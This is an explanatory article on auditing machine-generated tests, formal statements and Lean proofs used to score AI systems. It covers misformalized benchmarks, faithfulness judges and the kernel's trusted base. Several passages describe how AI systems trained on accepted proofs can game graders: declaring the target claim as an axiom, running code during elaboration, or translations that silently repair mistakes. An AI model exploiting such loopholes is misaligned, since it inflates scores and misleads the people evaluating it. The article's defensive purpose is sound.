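# Certifying machine-generated tests and proofs in AI evaluation

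## What a score rests on when machines write the tests and proofs

An AI evaluation gives an AI system a set of tasks and reports how well it did, usually as the percentage solved. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks that many developers share. In programming and mathematics, a program does most of the grading by running the system's code against tests or checking its proof step by step. AI models now write many of the tests and statements to prove, as well as the code and proofs being graded, and they write faster than people can read. An "artifact" here is anything that a score depends on and that someone can inspect. Certifying an artifact means establishing that it is right by some means other than trusting its author.

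### From task text to percentage

Suppose a benchmark holds 500 programming tasks, and one of them reads: "Write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns it in ascending order." This task text is the first artifact that a score rests on, and it can be wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five theorem-proving benchmarks, including ProverBench, and reports a ProverBench problem whose source text gives a false formula. The problem concerns whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, with u standing for y − 2x. Substitution turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, which leads to u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The benchmark's text swaps x and u. The pair x = 0, y = 1 solves the equation but does not satisfy the printed formula, so even a perfect translation of the text would be false.

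Next, a person or a model turns the text into something a machine can apply. For code, this is usually a test suite. Each test pairs an input, such as [3, 1, 2], with a way to judge the output, such as comparing it with [1, 2, 3]. The test oracle is whatever supplies the expected output. It is often a reference solution, a program that the benchmark's makers believe is correct. They run it on each input and store the output, so a bug in the reference solution becomes a wrong expected answer in the tests. Proof tasks use a formal statement instead of a test suite. This is the claim to be proved, written in a language that a proof checker can read. A formal statement that differs in meaning from the original problem is called a misformalization.

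A checker passes or fails the AI system's submission. The checker runs inside an execution environment, which consists of an operating system, particular versions of the language and its libraries, and limits on time and memory. A correct program can fail because the time limit is too tight. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that benchmarks tied to one release of a proof language can stop compiling within months.

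The last artifact is the tally, the rule that turns 500 verdicts into one number. It sets how many attempts each task allows, what counts as solved and which edition of the benchmark is used. The choice of edition causes trouble with miniF2F, a set of 488 mathematics problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions, and papers often omit which one their results come from.

Lean's developers run a public leaderboard, lean-eval, where most of these parts are visible. Anyone may propose a problem, and the developers review it before including it in a release. A program then checks each submitted solution and adds it to the leaderboard, so human judgment goes into the formal statements rather than the verdicts on solutions.

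A grader can err in two directions. A false accept is a wrong submission that the grader passes, and a false reject is a correct submission that the grader fails. If a system truly solves C of N tasks, the reported score is

(C + false accepts − false rejects) / N.

False accepts and false rejects can cancel out. If a system solves 300 of 500 tasks and the grader makes 20 false accepts and 20 false rejects, the system still gets its true score of 60%, despite 40 wrong verdicts. A second system that makes different kinds of errors might gain or lose ten points on the same tests. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected faulty statements and rescored AI provers, they found that the defects had raised some scores and lowered others. A system trained to pass the checker benefits from every false accept it can find, but not from looking for false rejects.

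### Sorting, by test and by proof

Take three tests for the sorting task, each with a stored expected output: the empty list, [2, 1] and [3, 1, 2]. Now take a program that makes a single pass from left to right and swaps any two neighbours that are out of order. It turns [2, 1] into [1, 2] and [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3], and it passes all three tests. On [3, 2, 1] it returns [2, 1, 3]. A passed test covers the inputs tried, and here the suite tried three. There are about 10⁹⁶ lists of ten 32-bit numbers alone, so no suite comes near to trying them all, and the useful question is which wrong programs a given suite would catch. (The mutation score, the share of deliberately broken programs that a suite catches, is one measure of that.)

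Stored answers can also cause false rejects, where a test fails a correct program. Suppose the task is instead to sort words by length, with no rule for ties, and the input is "bb", "aa", "c". Both "c", "bb", "aa" and "c", "aa", "bb" are correct. If the reference solution produced the first, a test that compares outputs exactly will fail every program that produces the second.

A test author can avoid both storing answers and the problem with ties by running the program on any input and checking a property of the output, namely that each element is no greater than the next. This suits machine-written tests well, since a generator can produce a million random lists without working out any answers. But a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list would pass every test, however many there are, because an empty list has no neighbouring elements to be out of order.

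The same gap opens in the formal version. Write f for the program and state the claim as

for every list L, f(L) is in ascending order.

If f always returns the empty list, the claim reduces to "the empty list is in ascending order", which holds by definition. The one-line proof is correct and covers every possible input list, which no test suite could do because there are infinitely many, but the program is useless. An accepted proof covers every case of its formal statement and nothing else, and this one doesn't specify how the output relates to the input. *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian's (2026) lecture notes for a course at MIT, defines a data type of sorted lists that requires a proof of order for each added element, and the empty list belongs to that type without any proof.

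The repair is to tie the output to the input, and it is easy to do this only halfway.

| Required besides ascending order | A wrong program that still passes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Returns the empty list |
| Output as long as the input | Returns that many zeros |
| Output holds the same values as the input | Drops repeats: [2, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2] |
| Same length and same values | Repeats the wrong one: [2, 1, 2] becomes [1, 1, 2] |
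| Output is a rearrangement of the input | None |

"Rearrangement" means that every value occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input. With that clause, the formal statement becomes "for every list L, f(L) is in ascending order and is a rearrangement of L". A list of whole numbers has exactly one ascending rearrangement, so the statement now determines the right output for every input. It is false for the program that always returns the empty list, since [1] is a counterexample, so a sound checker will never accept a proof of it. With the extra clause, the random tests also catch that program at the first non-empty list.

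The repaired statement still does not limit running time. A program that tries every possible order until it finds an ascending one satisfies the statement, even though a list of twenty different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Whether that program counts as wrong depends on the task text, which did not mention speed.

### Hard to find, easy to check

Few people can see at a glance which two numbers multiply to 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to check. It doesn't matter whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a machine that is usually wrong. The pair is a certificate, which is data produced along with an answer that lets a simple procedure confirm it. Proofs work the same way once every step is explicit. Finding a proof may take years or a vast amount of computing, but checking it only requires confirming that each step follows a fixed list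 of rules. Under the de Bruijn criterion, a proof system should produce complete proofs that a small, simple program can check on its own, so that users need to trust only that program. This design rule is named after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who began Automath, an early proof-checking system, in the 1960s. Freer and Subramanian conclude that an AI's search for a proof can therefore be as complex and unreliable as one likes.

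The criterion mattered a great deal in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof was roughly 17 million lines of code, far more than any person could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through Lean's checker and declared full confidence in the proof the day after the announcement.

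Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, a program for writing proofs that a computer can check. It began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for showing that software works as intended. Most AI-written formal proofs now use it. Programs, statements and proofs are all written in the same notation. Most users build on Mathlib, a community library that held about 266,000 theorems and 127,000 definitions in March 2026, according to Freer and Subramanian. A formal statement that uses a Mathlib definition depends on that definition being the right one for the problem.

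The kernel is the small program inside Lean that accepts or rejects a finished proof. Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof as an object of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by checking that the object has the type its author gave it. People and AI models seldom write these objects out, and instead call tactics, short commands that search for a proof and build the object. One example in the lecture notes proves that encrypting a single bit twice with the same one-bit key gives back the original bit. One tactic splits the claim into the four combinations of message and key, another computes each, and the kernel checks the resulting object. Because of this check, a bug in a tactic usually makes a proof fail rather than letting a false theorem through. Lean's main kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++, and the Riemann proof it checked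 is some two thousand times as long.

An axiom is a statement accepted without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses at most three axioms. One makes two statements equal when each implies the other. Another makes related objects equal when they are grouped together, as when the fractions 1/2 and 2/4 become one number. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, which picks an element from any collection that isn't empty. Any Lean file can declare more axioms. As Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out, if a file declares the target claim as an axiom, a solver can "prove" the claim by citing it. A single command lists all the axioms that a theorem uses. An unfinished proof, which Lean users mark with the word "sorry", also appears in that list as an axiom.

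The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted result to be true. For a Lean proof, it includes the logic, the axioms, the kernel, and the compiler and hardware that run the kernel. If the result is meant to answer an informal question, the trusted base also includes the formal statement and every definition it uses. The tactics and the AI system are not part of it. For a suite of tests with stored answers, the trusted base includes the reference solution, the code that compares outputs, the environment, and the assumption that a program that works on the tested inputs also works on the untested ones. The single-pass sorting program violates this assumption, which a proof makes unnecessary.

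### Honest and malicious proofs

How much checking a Lean proof needs depends on where it came from, so Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. An honest proof is an attempt at a valid proof. The proof and the tactics behind it may contain mistakes, but no code that serves only to get around the system. A malicious proof is written to mislead the reader, exploit bugs or compromise the machine. The manual explicitly classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

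The class describes what a checker has to withstand, so it can apply to a language model that intends nothing. As Freer and Subramanian note in passing, AI systems can end up optimized to produce code that compiles, whether or not it is correct. Training that rewards accepted proofs will also reward tricks that get a proof accepted. Building a Lean file can also run arbitrary code on the machine that builds it, before the kernel checks anything. According to the manual, the check marks in the editor are sufficient for honest work. For proof competitions with large rewards and for unaligned AI, it recommends Comparator, the Lean developers' tool that checks whether an untrusted file proves exactly a given statement. An AI evaluation whose score matters to the developer has much in common with such a competition.

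### The release of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The solve rate is therefore about 9% if every family counts and about 6% if only full solutions do.

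Around 45% of OpenAI's papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). On October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two relied. Xena notes that none of the three had Lean code. A kernel catches this kind of error because the step that depends on the wrong sign no longer follows. But one error affecting three papers is too little evidence to estimate how often the unformalized manuscripts are wrong. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, with changes that included repaired proofs and corrected claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

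The papers with Lean code raise a different difficulty, which is that the code may not prove the paper's main theorem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By November 12 Xena had a partial answer, in a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) reproduced on the social network Mathstodon. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that all the code did. Paper 194, for instance, announces an unrestricted proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. But the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Xena calls an impressive achievement in its own right. A grader that recorded only whether each paper's Lean code compiled would have credited the file with proving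 the whole conjecture.

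## Checking that the formal statement says what the task says

Lean's kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, so it accepts a valid proof even if the statement misrepresents the task. An auditor should check the statement before the proof. Every system that attempts the task is judged against the same statement, so a single error in it can invalidate every verdict. This check is feasible even when nobody could read the proof, because a statement is often only a few lines long, plus the definitions it uses.

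### The extreme value theorem in three versions

A calculus textbook might state the extreme value theorem as "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." On the real line, a compact set is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem, all of which compile. In each version, K is a compact set of real numbers and f is a function continuous on K.

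| Version | Further hypothesis | Conclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | K is not empty | There is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | True, and the intended theorem |
| B | None | Same as A | False |
| C | K is not empty | For every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) | True, but trivial |

In version A, one x has to work for every y, so f(x) is the maximum.

Version B fails on the empty set. The empty set is closed and bounded, and every function is continuous on it because it has no point where continuity could fail. The hypotheses therefore hold, but the conclusion is false because it requires the set to have an element. Version B is therefore false, and no prover can prove it. It is also the most literal translation of the textbook sentence, which doesn't say that the set must be nonempty, a condition mathematicians assume without noticing.

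Version C reverses the order of "there is" and "for every", which allows a different x for each y. Choosing x = y gives f(y) ≤ f(y), which completes the proof without using compactness or continuity. The function f(x) = x satisfies the conclusion of version C on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, even though it has no maximum there. A system that proves version C in one line gets credit for proving a central theorem of calculus.

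In a benchmark, version B is an impossible task that lowers every system's score, while version C gives systems a point they haven't earned. Mohammad and Sheikh consider errors like version C more likely to persist because nobody has a reason to question them, whereas somebody may eventually ask why no system ever solves version B.

### How to check a statement

Checking starts with the task text. Before formalizing exercises from a graduate algebra textbook, *LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites each one as a self-contained theorem, adding any notation or assumption that the exercise inherits from its chapter. One mathematician prepares the pair of informal and formal statements, and another compares them. The rewriting exposes some decisions, such as whether the statement should include the answer. One exercise asks for the order of each element in a certain group, and GPT-5's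 formal version listed the right answers, so a prover only has to confirm them, which is easier than the original exercise.

The next step is to read every definition the statement uses, including those in Mathlib, because a familiar name may not have the expected meaning. A reviewer can test a definition much like a program, by trying it on one object it should cover and one it should exclude. Lean's default settings can also silently turn a misspelled name into a new variable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning that feature off so that the file fails to compile instead.

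*CriticLean* (2025) provides a checklist for the hypotheses. It includes checking that every condition in the text appears in Lean, that each variable ranges over the right kind of number, and that a sequence starts at the right index, a₀ or a₁. It also covers slips such as writing "greater than zero" for "not equal to zero", and conditions that mathematicians leave unsaid, such as a divisor not being zero or a triangle's corners not lying on one line.

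Hypotheses can also contradict one another. The statement is then vacuous, because no object satisfies its hypotheses and any conclusion follows from them. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give a two-line example, "if p is prime and p = 4, then p is odd". Lean accepts a proof of it, and would also accept a proof that p is even from the same hypotheses.

Contradictions in published benchmarks are harder to spot. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem from an early edition of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, about an infinite word that repeats with minimal period N. The formal version required that no number below N be a period. Zero is below N, and every word has period zero because shifting it by zero places leaves it unchanged, so no word could meet the requirement. Another of their examples, from the large benchmark FormalMath, concerns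 a sequence whose terms a_d, summed over all divisors d of n, give 2ⁿ for every positive whole number n. The formal version omitted the condition that n be positive. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so at n = 0 the sum is 0 while 2⁰ is 1, and the hypothesis implies 0 = 1.

An auditor can check for inconsistent hypotheses by asking a prover to derive a contradiction from them alone. A derivation proves that they are inconsistent, but failure to find one may only mean that the prover is weak. A better test is to construct one example that satisfies all the hypotheses and have Lean confirm it. For version A of the extreme value theorem, the interval from 0 to 1 and the function f(x) = x are such an example.

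The next test is to try to prove the negation of the whole statement. If the proof succeeds, either the translation or the source is false. In one CombiBench problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in the plane is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. The original formal version did not require the points to be different, so all 997 could be in the same place. There would then be only one red point, which makes the claim false.

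A surprisingly short proof is also a sign that the formal statement may not match the task. Harmonic's prover Aristotle settled problem 124 on the list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, it did so because the formal statement was weaker than Erdős intended, which nobody noticed until the trivial proof appeared.

Substituting small and extreme cases, such as 0, 1, the empty set, equal points or a constant function, exposes many of the remaining faults. These cases matter particularly in Lean because a function there must return a value for every input of the right type. Lean and Mathlib therefore assign values by convention to expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined.

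| Expression | Value in Lean |
|---|---|
| 2 − 3, in the natural numbers | 0 |
| 7 / 2, in the natural numbers or the integers | 3 |
| 1 / 0, in the real numbers | 0 |
| Real square root of −1 | 0 |
| Real logarithm of 0 | 0 |
| Inverse of a matrix that has no inverse | The zero matrix |

These conventions are consistent and convenient for library authors, but they can change what a statement means. In another FormalMath problem from the audit, M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, M = {2, 5, 10, 17, …} and N = {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so N contains M. The formal version uses natural numbers throughout, so b² − 4b gives 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3, and N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}. The formal statement still requires M to be contained in N, which is false because 2 is in M but no longer in N.

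*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the matrix convention causes a similar problem. The text states that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. A reader assumes that the matrices have inverses. In Lean, the "inverse" of the zero matrix is zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies every hypothesis but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

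### Faults in published benchmarks

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi et al., ICML 2026) audits five Lean benchmarks and their forks (modified copies that other groups maintain), 13 variants in total. It sorts the faults by where they were introduced.

| Category | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Content missing or added | An Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases of equality, and the formal version drops the second part |
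| Fidelity | Mistranslation | "x divides y" becomes the quotient x/y |
| Fidelity | Wrong domain or definition | Natural numbers stand in for integers |
| Fidelity | Lean encoding | Subtraction stops at zero |
| Evaluation | The checker accepts a proof that it should reject | The file declares the target claim as an axiom |
| Maintenance | Decay, or a defect in the source | A library definition changes, or the original problem is false |

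The categories need different repairs. Missing content has to be added and a mistranslation rewritten, but changing the statements won't close a loophole in the checker. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also say that missing content typically makes a problem easier. That is true of a dropped goal, but dropping a hypothesis widens the claim and can make it false, as in version B.

Dropping a hypothesis can also be harmless. One of the audit's main examples is a linear algebra exercise about a linear map on a finite-dimensional space. The exercise is to prove that the space has a subspace that the map sends onto its whole range and that shares only the zero vector with the map's null space. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", which the audit calls a necessary condition, but the result holds without it. With the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, every subspace of a vector space has a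 complement, and any complement of the null space has the required properties. The translation therefore departs from the text but is still true, so an auditor's findings need checking too.

To cover thousands of statements, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote static checkers, programs that inspect a statement without trying to prove all of it. When a checker finds a division, for example, it looks for a guarantee that the divisor is not zero, tries a few tactics to derive one, and issues a warning only if they fail. Other checkers search for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and stray axioms.

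The checkers produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a mechanical certificate, such as a counterexample that Lean can confirm. (The figure 399 appears once in the paper's text, but the rows of its table add up to 398.) ProverBench, with 325 problems, accounts for 208 of the certified findings, mainly because the checkers flagged 199 uses of axioms there. Most of the uncertified findings are warnings about arithmetic, including 1,518 about division by zero and 796 about subtraction of natural numbers.

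None of these totals is an error rate. The 13 variants contain 10,318 entries, but the five benchmarks have only 6,844 problems, so many faults are counted several times. Two of the miniF2F variants contain identical statements divided differently into training and test sets, and each contributes the same 74 findings. A warning may also be a false alarm, for instance when the guarantee that a divisor is positive is inside a definition that the checker cannot interpret. The totals also omit errors such as a dropped subgoal or a swapped quantifier, which trigger no arithmetic warning.

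Ammanamanchi and colleagues used language models to filter out false alarms. On ProverBench this reduced the number of warnings from 427 to 277, and they report that the filter kept every confirmed fault. The best model they tried, Gemini 3.0 Flash, was right on 83.3% of 55 labelled warnings. Since it was wrong on about one in six, the filter can set the order in which people read the warnings, but they should not discard a warning based on the filter alone.

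Faulty statements can lower or raise a prover's score, depending on the fault. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems that their checkers had proved defective and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable, but solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also compared ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate problems, with an edition in which other researchers had repaired statements that were too weak. The provers' pass rates were lower on the repaired edition.

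miniF2F gives a better idea of the size of these effects. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found that the formal and informal statements disagreed for more than half of its 488 problems, and that 16 problems were unprovable. They corrected over 300 Lean statements. They then ran a full pipeline in which one model translated the informal problem and another tried to prove the result. The figures below are for the test half of the benchmark, with a translator from the Kimina project and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B as the prover.

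| Which proofs count | Original miniF2F | Corrected miniF2F |
|---|---|---|
| All that Lean accepts | 69.7% | 63.5% |
| Only those that also match the original problem | 40.2% | 60.2% |

On the original benchmark, 29.5 percentage points of the score came from proofs of something substantially easier than the competition problem. After the corrections, such proofs accounted for 3.3 points. The system's score rose by half under the stricter count, although the top row alone shows a slight drop.

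### Statements written by experts

Many benchmark statements come from models or hurried translation, and experts might be expected to do much better. AnnalsChallenge, which measures how well they do, contains the main theorems of 50 papers published since 2020 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal in the field. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) report that they wrote the Lean statements by hand over ten months, then reviewed each one for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and misreadings of the paper.

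After that review, they ran three AI audits on every file, first with Claude Fable 5, then with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, then with Claude Fable 5 again. They prompted the model to look for subtle errors in the statement and in every definition behind it, and suggested testing special cases. They also told it not to attempt the real proof, but to treat any simple proof or disproof as a sign of misformalization. People then reviewed the models' suggestions.

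The audits found nothing of mathematical significance for 32 papers. For 11 of the 50 papers (22%), they found mistakes in the formalization, even though specialists had already written and reviewed the statements. The team had graded all 207 candidate papers from 1 to 5 by how hard the main theorem would be to state in Lean. The error rate is more striking because 36 of the 50 papers it formalized were in the easiest grade.

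For the remaining 7 papers, the formalization was sound, but the published theorem lacked an assumption and was false without it. Nearly all the gaps were trivial. One theorem allows polynomials in zero variables and is false in that case. Another bounds a quantity using log ℓ, which is zero when ℓ is 1, so the inequality cannot hold there. Translating these theorems literally would have produced seven unprovable tasks. The team's policy was to state what the authors presumably meant and to ask them when that was unclear. A benchmark that follows this policy should record each change, since otherwise a later auditor will take it for an error.

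The team corrected all the faults before releasing the dataset in August 2026, and by early October nobody had reported another. By then outside groups had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. An accepted proof rules out the kind of fault in version B, because a sound kernel accepts no proof of a false statement, but it cannot rule out the kind in version C. Nobody knows how many mistakes all three audits missed, because nobody planted errors to see whether the models would find them.

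Larger collections need continual repair. Browning and colleagues report that FormalConjectures, a repository of mostly open problems, held 3,604 statements on October 2, 2026, and that its maintainers had merged 511 corrections of misformalizations. That is about one correction for every seven statements, although some statements may have needed more than one. The formal statement of an open problem is also hard to check in use, because there is no known proof that would fail if the statement were wrong.

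### Automatic measures of faithfulness

A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the original. People who produce thousands of statements want to measure faithfulness automatically, and the easiest thing to measure is whether a statement compiles. In *LEAN-GAP*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex got at least one declaration to compile for 95.5% of the textbook's exercises. A language model then rated 51.2% of Codex's files faithful and 4.6% vacuous. Lee and colleagues did not calibrate these ratings against experts, and they advise using them only to compare models. They conclude that no reliable automatic check of faithfulness exists.

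Judges of this kind can be badly wrong. Ospanov and colleagues tested one that has a model translate the Lean statement back into English and compare the result with the original. On the test half of miniF2F, it passed 97.5% of the statements from the Herald translator and 98.4% of those from Kimina, while human reviewers passed 62.7% and 90.6%. The judge was too lenient with both translators, and its pass rates showed almost none of the difference in quality between them.

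A judge can also flag too many errors that aren't there. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 their list of fault types and a set of 92 problems with known errors, it found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were real. Its score combining these two rates was highest for wrong definitions and lowest for errors in the original problem text.

Zhang and colleagues use two models as judges and accept a formal statement if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score it at least 9 out of 10. On 59 translations by Aristotle, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 91.5% of cases, compared with 76.3% for LeanScorer, an earlier automatic measure. Its acceptances were more reliable than its rejections. Reviewers confirmed 95.7% of the acceptances but considered between 19% and 23% of the rejected statements faithful. The human standard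 is also inconsistent, since any two reviewers agreed in only 76% to 91% of cases.

What a rejection means also depends on how good the translator is. Let e be the share of a translator's compiling statements that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful statements that the judge rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

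Suppose f and m are both 10%. If 30% of the statements are unfaithful, 79% of the rejections are real errors. If 1% are unfaithful, only 8% of the same judge's rejections are real errors. Zhang and colleagues saw this when GPT-5.2 alone judged translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 statements, but a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol classed only 4 as translation errors. That review is open to doubt because Opus was assessing some of its own work and the same procedure had missed about one error in six on cases labelled by people. Stronger evidence comes from nine pairs of statements that Lean proved equivalent, where GPT-5.2 had graded the two statements in each pair differently.

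When a trusted formal version already exists, a proof can replace a judge's opinion. A method called BEq searches for Lean proofs that the new statement and the trusted one imply each other. Zhang and colleagues applied it to 183 pairs of statements that their judges had accepted, and it certified 113. The other 70 remain undecided, because failing to find a proof does not show that two statements differ.

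On its own, the method cannot distinguish between two statements that are both theorems. Each implies the other, whatever they are about, because one can prove the conclusion and ignore the premise. Versions A and C of the extreme value theorem are equivalent in this sense. Zhang and colleagues therefore also require each proof to use the statement it starts from. Mohammad and Sheikh define a faithful statement as one provably equivalent to an acceptable formalization, and version C satisfies that definition.

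The test Mohammad and Sheikh use in practice is more useful than their definition. A model reads the informal text and writes "probes", which are claims that should either follow from the theorem or be enough to prove it. A program translates the probes into Lean and gives the prover 30 seconds on each. The short time limit keeps the prover from proving a hard conclusion from scratch, so the results depend largely on what follows easily from the statement. The method caught 89.6% of altered statements while wrongly flagging 3% of faithful ones. At the same false-alarm rate, a language-model judge caught 63.3%, and a test of whether the statement was provable caught 41.2%.

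Those figures come from statements that the researchers altered by fixed rules, such as dropping a hypothesis, and the probes target the same kinds of change. Detection fell to 66% for errors in converting between types of number or object. On 384 statements translated by a model, where any errors were the model's own, the method's agreement with experts was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between two experts was 0.81.

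Mohammad and Sheikh also report a case that their automatic probes missed. The text says that every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, meaning that if a structure-preserving map sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two elements to the same place. The Lean version replaced groups with monoids, which need not have inverses, and the claim is false if the map starts from a monoid. For example, take the natural numbers under addition, and send 0 to 0 and everything else to 1, where the operation on {0, 1} is taking the larger number. Only 0 goes to the identity, but 1 and 2 both go to 1. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a difference of convention that proofs cannot detect, but testing small cases by hand finds the fault. They recommend their method for deciding which statements experts should read first, not as a replacement for the experts.

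### Translations that repair mistakes

Some graders translate the submission itself. A system writes a proof in ordinary language, a model converts it into Lean, and Lean's kernel checks the result. The translation has to preserve the proof's mistakes as accurately as its correct steps.

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks undergraduates' linear algebra proofs in this way. Experts compared the tool's translations with what students had written in 137 proofs. The translation was unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). The combined rate of about 3.5% is misleadingly low, because catching errors depends on the rate for incorrect steps.

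In 12 cases the cause was a loop that LeanSide uses to get its translations to compile. A student might forget to transpose a matrix and multiply two matrices whose dimensions do not match. Lean cannot express that product, so the compiler reports an error, and the model revises the translation until the error disappears. The easiest revision is to insert the missing transpose, and the model did this despite instructions to keep the student's meaning even when it was wrong. If the kernel accepts the repaired step, the grader produces a false accept without any fault in the kernel or the proof.

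Zhang and colleagues found a related effect in translating theorem statements. When their agent was given compiler messages, the share of statements that compiled rose by 49.3 percentage points, but statements that their judges rejected as unfaithful accounted for 22.1 of those points.

LeanSide has a partial safeguard. A second model, which doesn't see the student's text, translates the Lean version of each step back into ordinary language for the student to check. Students agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps. But this relies on the author wanting to know about mistakes, and an AI system that earns points for accepted proofs gains nothing by objecting to a translation that hides its mistakes. A grader can instead treat a step that won't compile as a failure and investigate it, rather than fixing the text. The grader's makers can also insert known errors into correct proofs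 and count how many are still there after translation.

### Specifications for programs

A specification, the formal statement a program has to satisfy, can be incomplete, like the sorting specification that accepted an empty list. lean-zip is a larger example. Ten AI agents wrote this file-compression program in Lean and proved properties of it. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original.

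That is a strong guarantee about all such inputs, but it alone does not rule out a "compressor" that returns every file unchanged. Other proofs in the project cover the compression format. The theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed, while a program in use has to open files from unknown sources.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program. A Claude agent, which did not know that anyone had verified the code, ran it about 106 million times on automatically generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified part. It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the component that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. This component believed whatever size a file declared for its contents, so a tiny file could make the program request more memory than the machine had and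 crash. An auditor who listed the functions that the theorems mention would have seen that the archive reader was missing.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. A calculation of how much memory to reserve could overflow and give a very small number, and the program would then write past the end of the reserved space. No specification of lean-zip could have excluded this, because the proofs assume that the runtime works, which makes it part of the trusted base. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) lists a fix dated April 14, 2026, and added checks that turn similar overflows into crashes.

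## Checking a machine-written proof with a small kernel

Once the formal statement is right, an auditor still has to establish that the submitted file proves it. Other parts of Lean process the file first and pass the result to the kernel, which checks the logic. The file's author can influence those other parts, so most of the checks below are meant to ensure that the proof the kernel accepted is complete and proves the statement the grader asked for.

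### From source text to stored file

A proof of the theorem 1 + 0 = 1 can tell Lean to compute both sides. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes how Lean processes such a line. Lean parses the characters into a syntax tree and expands macros, which are shorthand for longer expressions. Elaboration then translates the result into a term, a fully explicit expression in the small language that the kernel reads. The elaborator has to determine that 1 and 0 are natural numbers here and look up what "+" means for them, because Lean uses the same sign for adding fractions, matrices and much else. Elaboration also runs tactics, such as the instruction to compute both sides, which here produces a term that proves 1 = 1.

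The kernel works out the type of that term and compares it with the stated theorem. 1 + 0 reduces to 1 by the definition of addition, so the two match and the kernel accepts the proof. Lean saves the theorem and its proof in an .olean file, and other files can import the theorem without repeating the work.

The elaborator does the complicated work so that the kernel can stay small. For example, it rewrites recursive functions in a form that guarantees they finish, so the kernel needs no separate test for endless loops. The drawback is that a lot of code runs before the kernel does. Lean also processes a file one command at a time, and each command can change how Lean reads the next.

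| Stage | What Lean does | What an untrusted author can do |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing and macros | Turns text into a syntax tree | Add notation that changes what later lines mean |
| Elaboration | Builds the explicit statement and proof | Run any program, including one that alters files on the machine |
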